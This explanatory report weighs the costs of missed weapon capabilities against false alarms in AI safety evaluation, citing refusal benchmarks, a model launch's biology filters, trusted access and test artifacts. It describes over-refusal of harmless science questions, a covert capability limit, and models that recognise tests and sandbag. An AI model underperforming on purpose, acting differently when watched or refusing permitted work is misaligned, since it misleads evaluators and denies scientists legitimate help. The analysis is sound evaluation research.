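A miss matters until the developer discovers it and adds the safeguards, or until attackers can get the same help elsewhere. An attack is unlikely to reveal the miss, since even Righetti's higher figure puts the chance of one at 1% a year. It is easier to predict when attackers will have an alternative, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to catch up with the best closed models after a delay. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the delay at 6 to 12 months, but cites sources from 2024 and 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the gap has narrowed considerably. Once an equally capable open-weight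 model exists, safeguards on the closed model prevent little, because attackers can switch.

If safeguards would avert 80% of the harm and the open-weight equivalent is a year away, Righetti's estimate implies that a miss would lead to 9,600 deaths, valued at about $84 billion. If safeguards would avert only half the harm and the equivalent is three months away, the figure falls to 1,500 deaths. Replacing Righetti's estimate with the six experts' increase of 2,000 deaths a year lowers it to 250, or about $2 billion. The highest result is nearly forty times the lowest, though all of these assumptions are defensible, so an evaluator should work with a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

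The estimate changes when the model being released is open-weight, because a miss is harder to correct. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model can add filters or withdraw the model, although it cannot take back answers already given. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Withholding the model is therefore the main way to prevent the harm, and it would prevent nearly all of the harm that release would add.

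How long that harm lasts depends on what other developers release. If one would have released an equally capable open-weight model three months later, the miss brought the danger forward by three months. If none would have, the harm continues for as long as people keep copies, and over five years Righetti's estimate would amount to 60,000 deaths. An open-weight release, which can't be reversed, therefore deserves a lower threshold probability than a closed one, unless an equivalent open-weight model is about to appear anyway.

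All these figures already account for how rarely anyone attempts an attack, so including that rarity in p in the threshold formula would count it twice. They also leave out larger groups, states and every weapon other than a contagious virus, so the total cost of a miss could be higher.

### Why chemical weapons need a separate estimate

Chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so an attacker can harm more people only by exposing more people directly, whereas a contagious virus can spread far beyond the place of release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. After failing with biological agents, it made the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Matching Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year would take 120 additional chemical attacks every year, each killing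 100 people.

The harm from a miss depends more on whether the weapon is contagious than on whether it is biological. Most bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and Righetti notes that they killed nine people in total. A very large anthrax attack could be as deadly as a pandemic, but Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could carry one out.

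The controls on materials differ too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit plants that handle certain listed chemicals, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Righetti suspects that general biological equipment is easier to obtain than closely monitored chemicals. If materials are the main obstacle, advice from an AI model would help a chemical attacker less than a biological one.

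History doesn't entirely support this. In a database that Righetti uses, terrorists who sought a biological weapon acquired one in 26 of 130 cases, or 20%. In the other 451 cases, which include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, they acquired one about half the time. The database probably overstates success rates because failed attempts are harder to discover. Still, chemical attacks may well be more frequent than biological ones, as well as less deadly.

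A developer with one threshold for "chemical or biological" weapons is therefore combining two hazards that would do very different amounts of harm if missed. Suppose that missing a biological hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold probability 1%. If missing a chemical hazard is a hundredth as bad as missing a biological one, and a false alarm is equally bad in both cases, the chemical threshold is about 50%. An evaluator might be right to restrict a model on weak evidence of biological capability but not on equally weak evidence of chemical capability. The chemical evidence is usually weaker because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, evaluators have given chemical risks less attention.

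### The case that the risk is overstated

Some researchers doubt that language models add much to the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One found that students without scientific training could gather worrying information from chatbots, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by the research institute RAND, with 45 participants, and by OpenAI, with 100, included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from using a chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but didn't fully describe its methods. The same consultancy was involved in three of the four studies.

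Peppin and colleagues also point to physical bottlenecks. Getting information is an early step in a long chain, and an attacker then needs equipment, materials and skills that people usually learn through lab work. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that evaluators should study the whole chain, not just a model's biological knowledge.

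The studies they reviewed are now old. Bengio and colleagues note that such studies dated quickly as models improved, and that a later trial found models helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. They also mention that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But they call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed and say larger studies are needed.

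Righetti's calculation already accounts for the physical bottlenecks, which newer models do not remove. Righetti assumes that only about 1% of science graduates could make a virus today, and that many of those would fail outside ideal conditions. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could currently overcome both obstacles, with an interval from 23,000 to 405,000 that includes the sceptics' figure of 30,000. A lower starting figure does not necessarily mean that AI adds less harm, because it leaves more people for AI to help, provided that advice can make up for missing experience.

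The main disagreement is over whether AI can help novices carry out the procedures. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to do so even under supervision. Others replied that many claims about hands-on skill come from cases in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the techniques have become simpler since. Righetti's estimates of how long attackers would persist favour the sceptics. Of the would-be attackers who put in at least a month of work, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. AI would have to speed up novices a great deal to help most of them before they gave up.

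Much of the sceptics' evidence is therefore more about p, the probability that a particular model is hazardous, than about the cost of missing a hazardous one. Someone could doubt that any model raises novices' success by 10 percentage points and still accept Righetti's estimate of the harm such a model would cause. The very low share of people who would attempt an attack is a stronger reason to doubt the cost, but there is too little evidence on this point to settle it.

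### Models that add nothing new

Some developers argue that releasing a capable model changes little if people can already download an equally capable one. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new open-weight models with existing tools, though it also says most evaluations don't do this systematically.

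Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses this reasoning for the company's first open-weight model. Reflection rates Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. In a comparison with twelve such models, Beam came eleventh of the thirteen on each of two DNA-design tasks and eighth on a test of advanced biology. But it tied for third on a virology test and came first, with 61%, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. All thirteen models beat the human benchmark of 31% on that last test, so the existing models are not an obviously safe baseline.

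Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that gap came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

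The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group working without a model, and the participants had less training than the novices described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold or OpenAI's High level. The groups were also very small. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time. For chemical weapons, the only benchmark score behind the rating comes from a multiple-choice test, on which Beam scored 62% and the best model 78%.

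The underlying argument still holds when two models are interchangeable, because the time until an equivalent exists is then zero, which makes the cost of a miss zero in the formula. However, similar test scores do not make models interchangeable. Reflection says Beam needs three to four times less computing power than many models of its class, so more people could afford to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also cautions that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm could follow later.

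Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can each pass the test and still add up to a large risk. Suppose ten developers release open-weight models in turn, and each model raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus by one percentage point over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together they have produced the 10-point increase in Righetti's first threshold. Beam's lead on the pathogen test was a trivial 0.3 points, but the next developer can now include Beam in its own comparison.

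A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, for example, would count all ten steps. But a fixed baseline also counts harm that would have happened without the new model, so it overstates how much harm withholding that model would prevent. Evaluators need the fixed baseline to judge whether a model is hazardous and the current one to estimate how much harm a miss would cause. If a hazardous model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, restricting it will prevent little harm, and governments will have to rely more on other defences, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early.

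## Estimating what a false alarm costs

The threshold formula also uses C, the cost of acting on a case that turns out to be harmless. Here, that means putting safeguards on an AI model that didn't need them. Filters interrupt harmless work, and the release may come later. The developer spends money on classifiers and security, and some users move to models with weaker protections.

Researchers have measured only part of the harm a false alarm does. They can count how often a filter blocks harmless questions, but they have little evidence beyond what developers and users assert about the value of the lost work, the length of any delay and the number of users who leave. This harm is still easier to study than the harm from a miss, because filters block people every day and attacks are very rare. A developer can even study it after a correct alarm, because a vaccine researcher whose question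 is blocked loses the same amount of time whether or not the model is dangerous.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's safeguards automatically redirected certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable Claude model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. They redirected almost every biology request. The less capable model was Claude Opus 4.8 at first and Opus 5 by August.

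Anthropic concluded from its capability tests that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic also had trouble separating dangerous requests from useful ones. Its examples of useful work are live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of research on snake venom. Someone who wants a weapon can exploit this difficulty by presenting the work as ordinary research. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to tell the two apart, so it blocked nearly everything. It says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months".

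A broad filter probably harmed users less than a delay would have. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no redirection. If the other 5% had been worthless, and all sessions were equally valuable, a one-month delay would have lost users as much value as 20 months of filtering. But biologists gained little from the earlier release, since they couldn't use the new model for their work either way. The length of the avoided delay is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had a commercial reason to release early. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

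Users complained almost at once. Goldman reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests set off the filters, sometimes stopping a session mid-task. These are anecdotes, and much of the anger at launch was about a different restriction. Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to some questions about building AI models, and it agreed within a day or so to make that restriction visible.

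In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology redirections fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, as do more clinical questions from healthcare professionals. The filter still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The filter also still redirects a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

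The 85% figure implies that, for about two months, at least 85 of every 100 biology redirections were for requests that Anthropic later decided it could allow. It doesn't show how many hazardous requests now get through. Suppose the old filter redirected 100,000 requests, of which 10 were hazardous, and the new one redirects about 15,000. Redirections have fallen by about 85% whether the new filter catches all 10 hazardous requests or only 2, because eight requests barely change a total that large. Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could cover a wide range of miss rates. An evaluator would need the share of hazardous test requests that each version caught, including requests written to get around the filter.

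Anthropic judged Fable 5 hazardous, and if it was right, the lost work resulted from a correct alarm rather than a false one. The case is still useful for estimating C, although it probably overestimates it. The skills that would help someone design a weapon overlap heavily with those that help a scientist design a drug. A model that falls short of the threshold is therefore likely to be less useful to biologists than one that crosses it, so they lose less when a developer restricts it.

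The revision also took several weeks of work by Anthropic's staff and outside experts, on top of the computing needed to run classifiers on users' traffic. Anthropic's account of the work doesn't include a cost figure. An evaluator should count only part of this spending as a cost of a false alarm. A developer can reuse a good classifier on its next model, which may well be hazardous, and better security protects the company's own property from theft even if the model is harmless.

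### How often filters block harmless questions

To compare filters across companies, evaluators need to put the same questions to all of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Massachusetts, built a benchmark for this. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts, written by 15 experts with PhDs and sorted into three tiers of risk:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
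|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow set of most dangerous topics | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: risky topics with legitimate scientific uses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

A model should refuse the first two tiers for ordinary users and answer the third. The researchers gave each prompt to a model ten times. Unless the developer's own filter stopped the request, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A response that contained it counted as an answer even if it included warnings, and a response that gave generic information instead counted as a refusal.

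Among 52 models tested between April and July 2026, refusal rates on hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3%.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, since developers keep adjusting their filters after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows two companies making very different choices in the autumn:

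| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | about 97% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | about 99% |

In the November figures, Claude's filter stops another 19 of every 100 hazardous prompts and blocks another 42 of every 100 harmless ones. If real users behaved like the benchmark and one request in 100,000 were hazardous, the stricter filter would block about 220,000 more harmless requests for each additional hazardous one it stopped. If the time lost to a blocked question is worth a dollar, the stricter filter is worth using only if stopping one more hazardous request is worth at least $220,000. It could be worth that much for a model that could help cause an epidemic, but most hazardous requests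 would never lead to an attack.

Real users' questions differ from the benchmark's, though. SecureBio deliberately wrote many of its harmless prompts to be close to dangerous ones, to test whether models could tell a general question about a dangerous subject from a dangerous question. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier are of this kind, including virology, biosafety and bioweapons. Marshall and colleagues found that the two strictest models' refusals of harmless prompts were concentrated in these themes.

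A filter can therefore block many of the harmless prompts on BioTIER but few of the questions ordinary users ask. If the prompts are spread evenly over the themes, about 42% are near the boundary. A filter that blocked all of these and 2% of the rest would block 43% of the harmless prompts on BioTIER, the same share as Opus 5.5 in November. If only one in 100 ordinary biology questions is near the boundary, the same filter would block about 3% of ordinary questions, and the 220,000 blocked requests would fall to fewer than 16,000.

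This doesn't make the October result acceptable. Opus 5.5 refused about 63% of the harmless prompts, so under the same assumption it must have refused more than a third of those that were nowhere near the boundary. A low average also doesn't help people whose work is near the boundary, such as biosafety officers and virology students. They routinely ask borderline questions, so the benchmark may be closer than the average to the refusal rate they see.

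The benchmark also understates how much false alarms hinder professionals, because it counts a refusal in the dual-use tier as correct. More than a third of the "hazardous" prompts are ones that SecureBio thinks a verified researcher should be able to ask. A model that refuses 99% of the hazardous set is therefore blocking useful work for virologists with a legitimate reason for asking.

Grok's results don't prove that its filter balances false alarms and misses better, either. BioTIER records whether a model answers, but not whether the answer is accurate or would help anyone. Its prompts are single, direct questions, whereas a determined attacker would rephrase the question, split it up or try another language. A hazardous answer from a more capable model would also help an attacker more, so two developers could reasonably choose different settings.

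A filter can become stricter without blocking more harmless work if its classifier improves. Between two runs in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of hazardous prompts to refusing 73.5%, with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones. Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless prompts, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. Some of what users lose at any given time is therefore due to a crude classifier, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that this loss will last as long as the alarm does.

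### Putting a value on the lost work

A count of blocked requests is of little use for estimating C without an estimate of what each answer was worth. When the filter sends a user to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference between the two answers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores that allow a rough estimate of this loss, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so the public filters lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, so a scientist whose whole field is blocked and who has to use Opus 5.5 instead loses almost 17 points compared with Mythos.

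Converting points on a test into money takes guesswork. Suppose that 200,000 life scientists each lose an hour a week for 50 weeks, and that an hour of their time is worth $60. They would lose $600 million worth of work a year. By the estimates in the last section, a miss would cost about $84 billion if it mattered for a year. The threshold probability would then be about 0.7%, so even a small chance of hazard would justify the safeguards. In the less alarming case, a miss would cost about $2 billion over three months. The scientists would lose $150 million worth of work in that time, and the threshold would be about 7%.

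It makes sense to use the same period for false alarms and misses, because both scientists and attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model once one is released.

Delayed treatments may be a larger loss than the hours. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and filters delay it by one month, about 830 people die who would have lived. That is more than three times the last section's lowest estimate of deaths from a miss, 250. Anthropic has reported that its own experts did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5, so a delay of this kind isn't absurd.

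A month saved in the laboratory doesn't necessarily bring a drug to patients a month sooner. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* points out that much of the effort to speed up drug development depends more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capability. Scientists who lose access to the best model can also use the second-best one. Filters could plausibly cause deaths by delaying drugs, but nobody has measured this effect, and an evaluator who includes it should show the estimate with and without it.

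### Users who go elsewhere

Biologists can switch to another model when a filter blocks their question. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick in September, when Opus 5.5 was new. They asked several models to research how a soap-like chemical helps remove human DNA from patient samples, so that laboratories can look for microbes in what remains. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the researchers wrote "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" beside the refusal in their results table. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored Opus 5's answer at 75%, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their highest effort setting. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

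The comparison used one question, and the person who wrote it also marked the answers. The open-weight models had an advantage in the headline results because Opus 5 ran at a lower effort setting. At Opus 5's setting, none of them beat it, and DeepSeek scored 60%. The comparison illustrates that a researcher can sometimes replace a refused answer with one of similar quality within minutes, but it can't show how often that works or how many researchers have switched for good.

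If scientists can easily switch to another model, they lose less time to a false alarm than the earlier calculation suggests, perhaps only the few minutes it takes to switch instead of an hour a week. But attackers can switch too. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, though an answer isn't necessarily useful help. Since open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones, both scientists and attackers would miss the restricted model most on the hardest tasks.

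Switching has other harmful effects that neither calculation includes. A closed model's developer can watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, but it can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that loses biologists as customers also has a commercial reason to loosen its filters, whatever its evaluators think. Users who have seen a model refuse a question about soap may take its developer's next warning less seriously.

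### Alarms that nobody can check

Some alarms are about the person asking. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five research cases it had found suspicious. Tom's Guide reported that the company had cut off a group of researchers after their behaviour raised alarms (*Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

When a company stops researchers because of possible weapons work, it is hard to tell whether that was a false alarm, because no attack follows whether they intended to build a weapon or were working on a vaccine. If they were working on a vaccine, they lose their tool for nothing. An investigation could check their employer, funding and safety approvals, which would catch an impostor, but it couldn't establish what a real scientist would have done with the results.

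With five such cases, the number of false alarms could be anything from zero to five, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can assume that all five were prevented attacks or that all five were overblocking. Outside reviewers could narrow the range by examining the evidence and recording how likely they thought harmful intent was in each case, but some cases would remain uncertain.

### What trusted access solves

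A developer that can't tell whether its alarm is false can still reduce the alarm's cost by exempting the people who lose most from it. Under this approach, called trusted access, vetted users get a version of the model with fewer restrictions. In the illustration above, safeguards cost life scientists $600 million a year. If a programme admitted the people who bear 70% of that loss and lifted all the restrictions that affected them, the cost would fall to $180 million plus the expense of vetting. The same safeguards would still apply to everyone else. C falls much more than B, so safeguards become worthwhile at a lower probability of hazard.

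Anthropic's version is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude models with looser biology filters. In late August, 11 weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but biologists and chemists could still use only the Opus models for professional research. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up an access programme for its stronger Mythos models and had just enrolled the first participants. By November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

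OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, although some blocks remain.

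These programmes work best for large, established institutions such as universities and drug companies, which can produce safety committees and contracts. A student, a small clinic or an independent researcher may have nothing to show. Anthropic requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, which may deter even an approved company if it is working on an unpatented drug. Anthropic is developing a way to run the monitoring on the customer's own systems. Users can also lose access for political reasons, as they did when US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time.

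Vetting can turn away honest scientists if it is too strict, or admit someone dangerous if it is too lax. Marshall and colleagues list its problems as shared credentials, impersonation, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. Experience and a good employer don't guarantee that someone is safe. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Trusted access gives the least restricted model to people who already have skills and equipment, so a mistake in vetting could be worse than a mistake by a public filter. Monitoring approved users reduces this risk, but it again produces alarms that nobody can confirm.

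Open-weight developers can't offer trusted access in the same way, because they have no control over copies of the model. If an evaluator wrongly judges such a model hazardous and the developer withholds it, all users lose access, including those who would never have asked about biology. As argued in the previous section, the threshold probability should be lower for open-weight releases because a miss is so hard to undo. But a false alarm also does more harm there, which is a reason to raise the threshold again. How much to raise it depends on what else people can use in the meantime.

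## Finding what makes a test read too low or too high

An evaluator who has put figures on B and C still needs p, the probability that the model is hazardous, and most of the evidence for p comes from test scores. A score depends on both the model and how someone ran the test. A measurement artifact is a feature of the test that raises or lowers the score. Artifacts that lower scores lead to misses, and those that raise them lead to false alarms.

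### Effort, tools and time

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. A model that fails on one attempt without tools may succeed with clearer instructions, a search engine, more computing time or several attempts. An attacker with months to work would try all of these, so a quick test can make a hazardous model look harmless. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test configuration unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

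It is hard to know when elicitation is sufficient. On the RNA design test that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure and charge for a model's work. MCNAIR notes that those tokens cost $50 at the public model's price, while a researcher in the field earns $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The model passed Anthropic's 75th-percentile mark, but Anthropic doesn't credit it with reaching the higher mark, the best human score. A larger budget might have changed that.

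In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a limit of 24 hours and two million tokens, along with eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but because it received all three advantages at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The reports may also have given it more help than an attacker would get, since the grades came from real measurements of RNA sequences and an attacker would need a laboratory to produce anything similar.

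The best check is to run the test at several budgets and plot the scores, as MCNAIR recommends. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the published figure is a lower limit. The evaluator can keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what an attacker could afford. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that its elicitation should match the resources of the attackers that worry the developer. The reviewers give the developer 75% on this point and ask what resources it assumes attackers have.

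The number of attempts matters too. Anthropic ran each model eight times on the RNA test and compared the average with the human scores, but one of Mythos 5.1's attempts beat every human at prediction. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, someone who can recognize a success has an 83% chance of getting one in eight tries, but someone who picks an answer at random has only a 20% chance. The average is therefore the better guide to what a novice would get, and the best attempt is closer to what an expert could get.

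Broken tools also lower scores. Twelve days after publishing its results for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that tool errors had affected some of the biology tests, and it made very small changes to the scores. Tool problems may have affected the human exercises for Mythos 5.2 more. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic writes that teams ran into significant operational problems, which it attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Evaluators can find such problems by reading the logs, where a software error looks different from a wrong answer, and then repeat the affected runs.

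Timeouts are harder to interpret. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse pathogen genomes for public health, counts a run that times out as incorrect, because experts using the right methods finish well within the limit. That is reasonable if the model was pursuing a bad approach, but a slow server can also cause a timeout. Repeating a few of these runs with a longer limit would show which was the cause.

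### Testing a version that nobody will use

Developers often begin testing before training ends. Anthropic did much of its testing of Mythos 5 on an early version without refusal training, as it did with Mythos 5.1. It expected the early version of Mythos 5 to have broadly similar capabilities to the final one, but did not compare them directly. Later training usually makes a model more capable, so results from an early version are more likely to be too low than too high.

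Anthropic based its CB-2 clearance of Mythos 5.1 mostly on human exercises in which most participants used the early version of the model. It suspects the weaknesses they found were somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. It says the final version readily shows similar weaknesses, and that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. An evaluator can measure this difference by giving both versions the same tasks, chosen so that neither refuses, and can remove the problem by repeating the human exercises on the final model.

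Even a test of the final model starts to go out of date once the model is released, because users develop better tools and instructions. The tests also change. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about practical lab problems, to let newer models use their reasoning settings. Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1, and the reversal suggests that a gap of a few points on this test is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. A developer that clears a model should set a date to retest it with the best tools then available.

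### Refusals that count as failures

A model that refuses a question may know the answer, so marking refusals wrong can make its score too low. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused 222 of them, or 17.4%. With refusals marked wrong, it scored 79.7% and came last. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, slightly above the other three models, which refused almost nothing.

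Neither figure is necessarily right. Fable 5's true score is 79.7% if it would have got every refused question wrong, and 97.2% if it would have got them all right. The truth is probably near the top of that range, since all three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. But on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, so the same calculation gives a range from 0.4% to 99.7%, which is almost no information about what the model can do.

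Test designers disagree about how to score refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks them as wrong because an exam is meant to measure correct answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves them out of the pass rate and reports them separately. The first rule suits someone choosing a product, because a refusal is useless to the buyer. An evaluator looking for hidden ability should prefer the second. In weapons testing, however, the questions a model refuses are likely to be the most dangerous ones, so leaving them out discards much of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

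Refusals can also be hard to identify. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that they varied between companies and between runs, so it classified each run from the full record of what the model did. An outsider who tests Fable 5 through the ordinary app may end up grading a weaker model's answers, because the app redirects flagged questions. Okonkwo and colleagues used the developer interface and confirmed that it named Fable 5 on all 1,945 refused items across their tests.

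The usual way to keep refusals from lowering a score is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic does. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions. Testing such a version also replaces one source of error with another if the version is less capable in other ways.

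### Models that recognize a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Either would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

Evaluation awareness is becoming more common. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits examined behaviour rather than biological capability, so they don't show that 43% of capability scores are wrong. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic's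 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Evaluators can look for underperformance by comparing a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones of similar difficulty. A model that does much worse on the dangerous tasks may be holding back, although leftover refusal training could have the same effect. Researchers can also try to recover the missing ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered nearly all of it in models deliberately trained to hide it. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging in other models, because a model unintentionally trained to underperform might be harder to correct.

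### Scores that flatter the model

If test questions appeared in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers. A model that can solve half of a set of new problems will score 60% instead of 50% if it has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. This problem, called contamination, matters most when a test is meant to measure reasoning, because a test of knowledge is meant to measure which facts a model has memorized.

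Contamination is hard to measure from outside because developers rarely disclose everything they trained on. An evaluator can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops, but preventing contamination by keeping test material private works better. The RNA sequences in Anthropic's design test have never been published, and *BioSecBench-Surveillance* released only a few examples and restricts access to the rest.

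Multiple-choice questions reward guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. The standard correction is

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of options. If each question on Reflection's multiple-choice chemistry test had four options, Beam's 62% would become 49% and the best model's 78% would become 71%. The correction assumes blind guessing, so it is too small for a model that can rule out some of the wrong options.

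The answer format has a less predictable effect. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that the VCT can ask for one correct option, for every correct statement in a list, or for a written answer. Guessing is unlikely to work when a model must find every correct statement, because a list of five with at least one true has 31 possible answers. Models did worse in this format than on single-choice questions, as expected, but they also did worse than when they wrote their own answers. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a written test is harder, and should compare scores only when the format was the same.

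Human baselines can also mislead. On the VCT, Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as expert virologists who had internet access and questions in their own areas, but that doesn't make it twice as good as a virologist. According to Ho and Berg, the questions are so specialized that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. A real virologist could also run an experiment or ask a colleague. The RNA test has a stronger baseline because its participants came from the top of the job market. Anthropic's virus-shell test has no human participants, so its baseline is weaker. Evaluators should check how skilled the participants were, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard.

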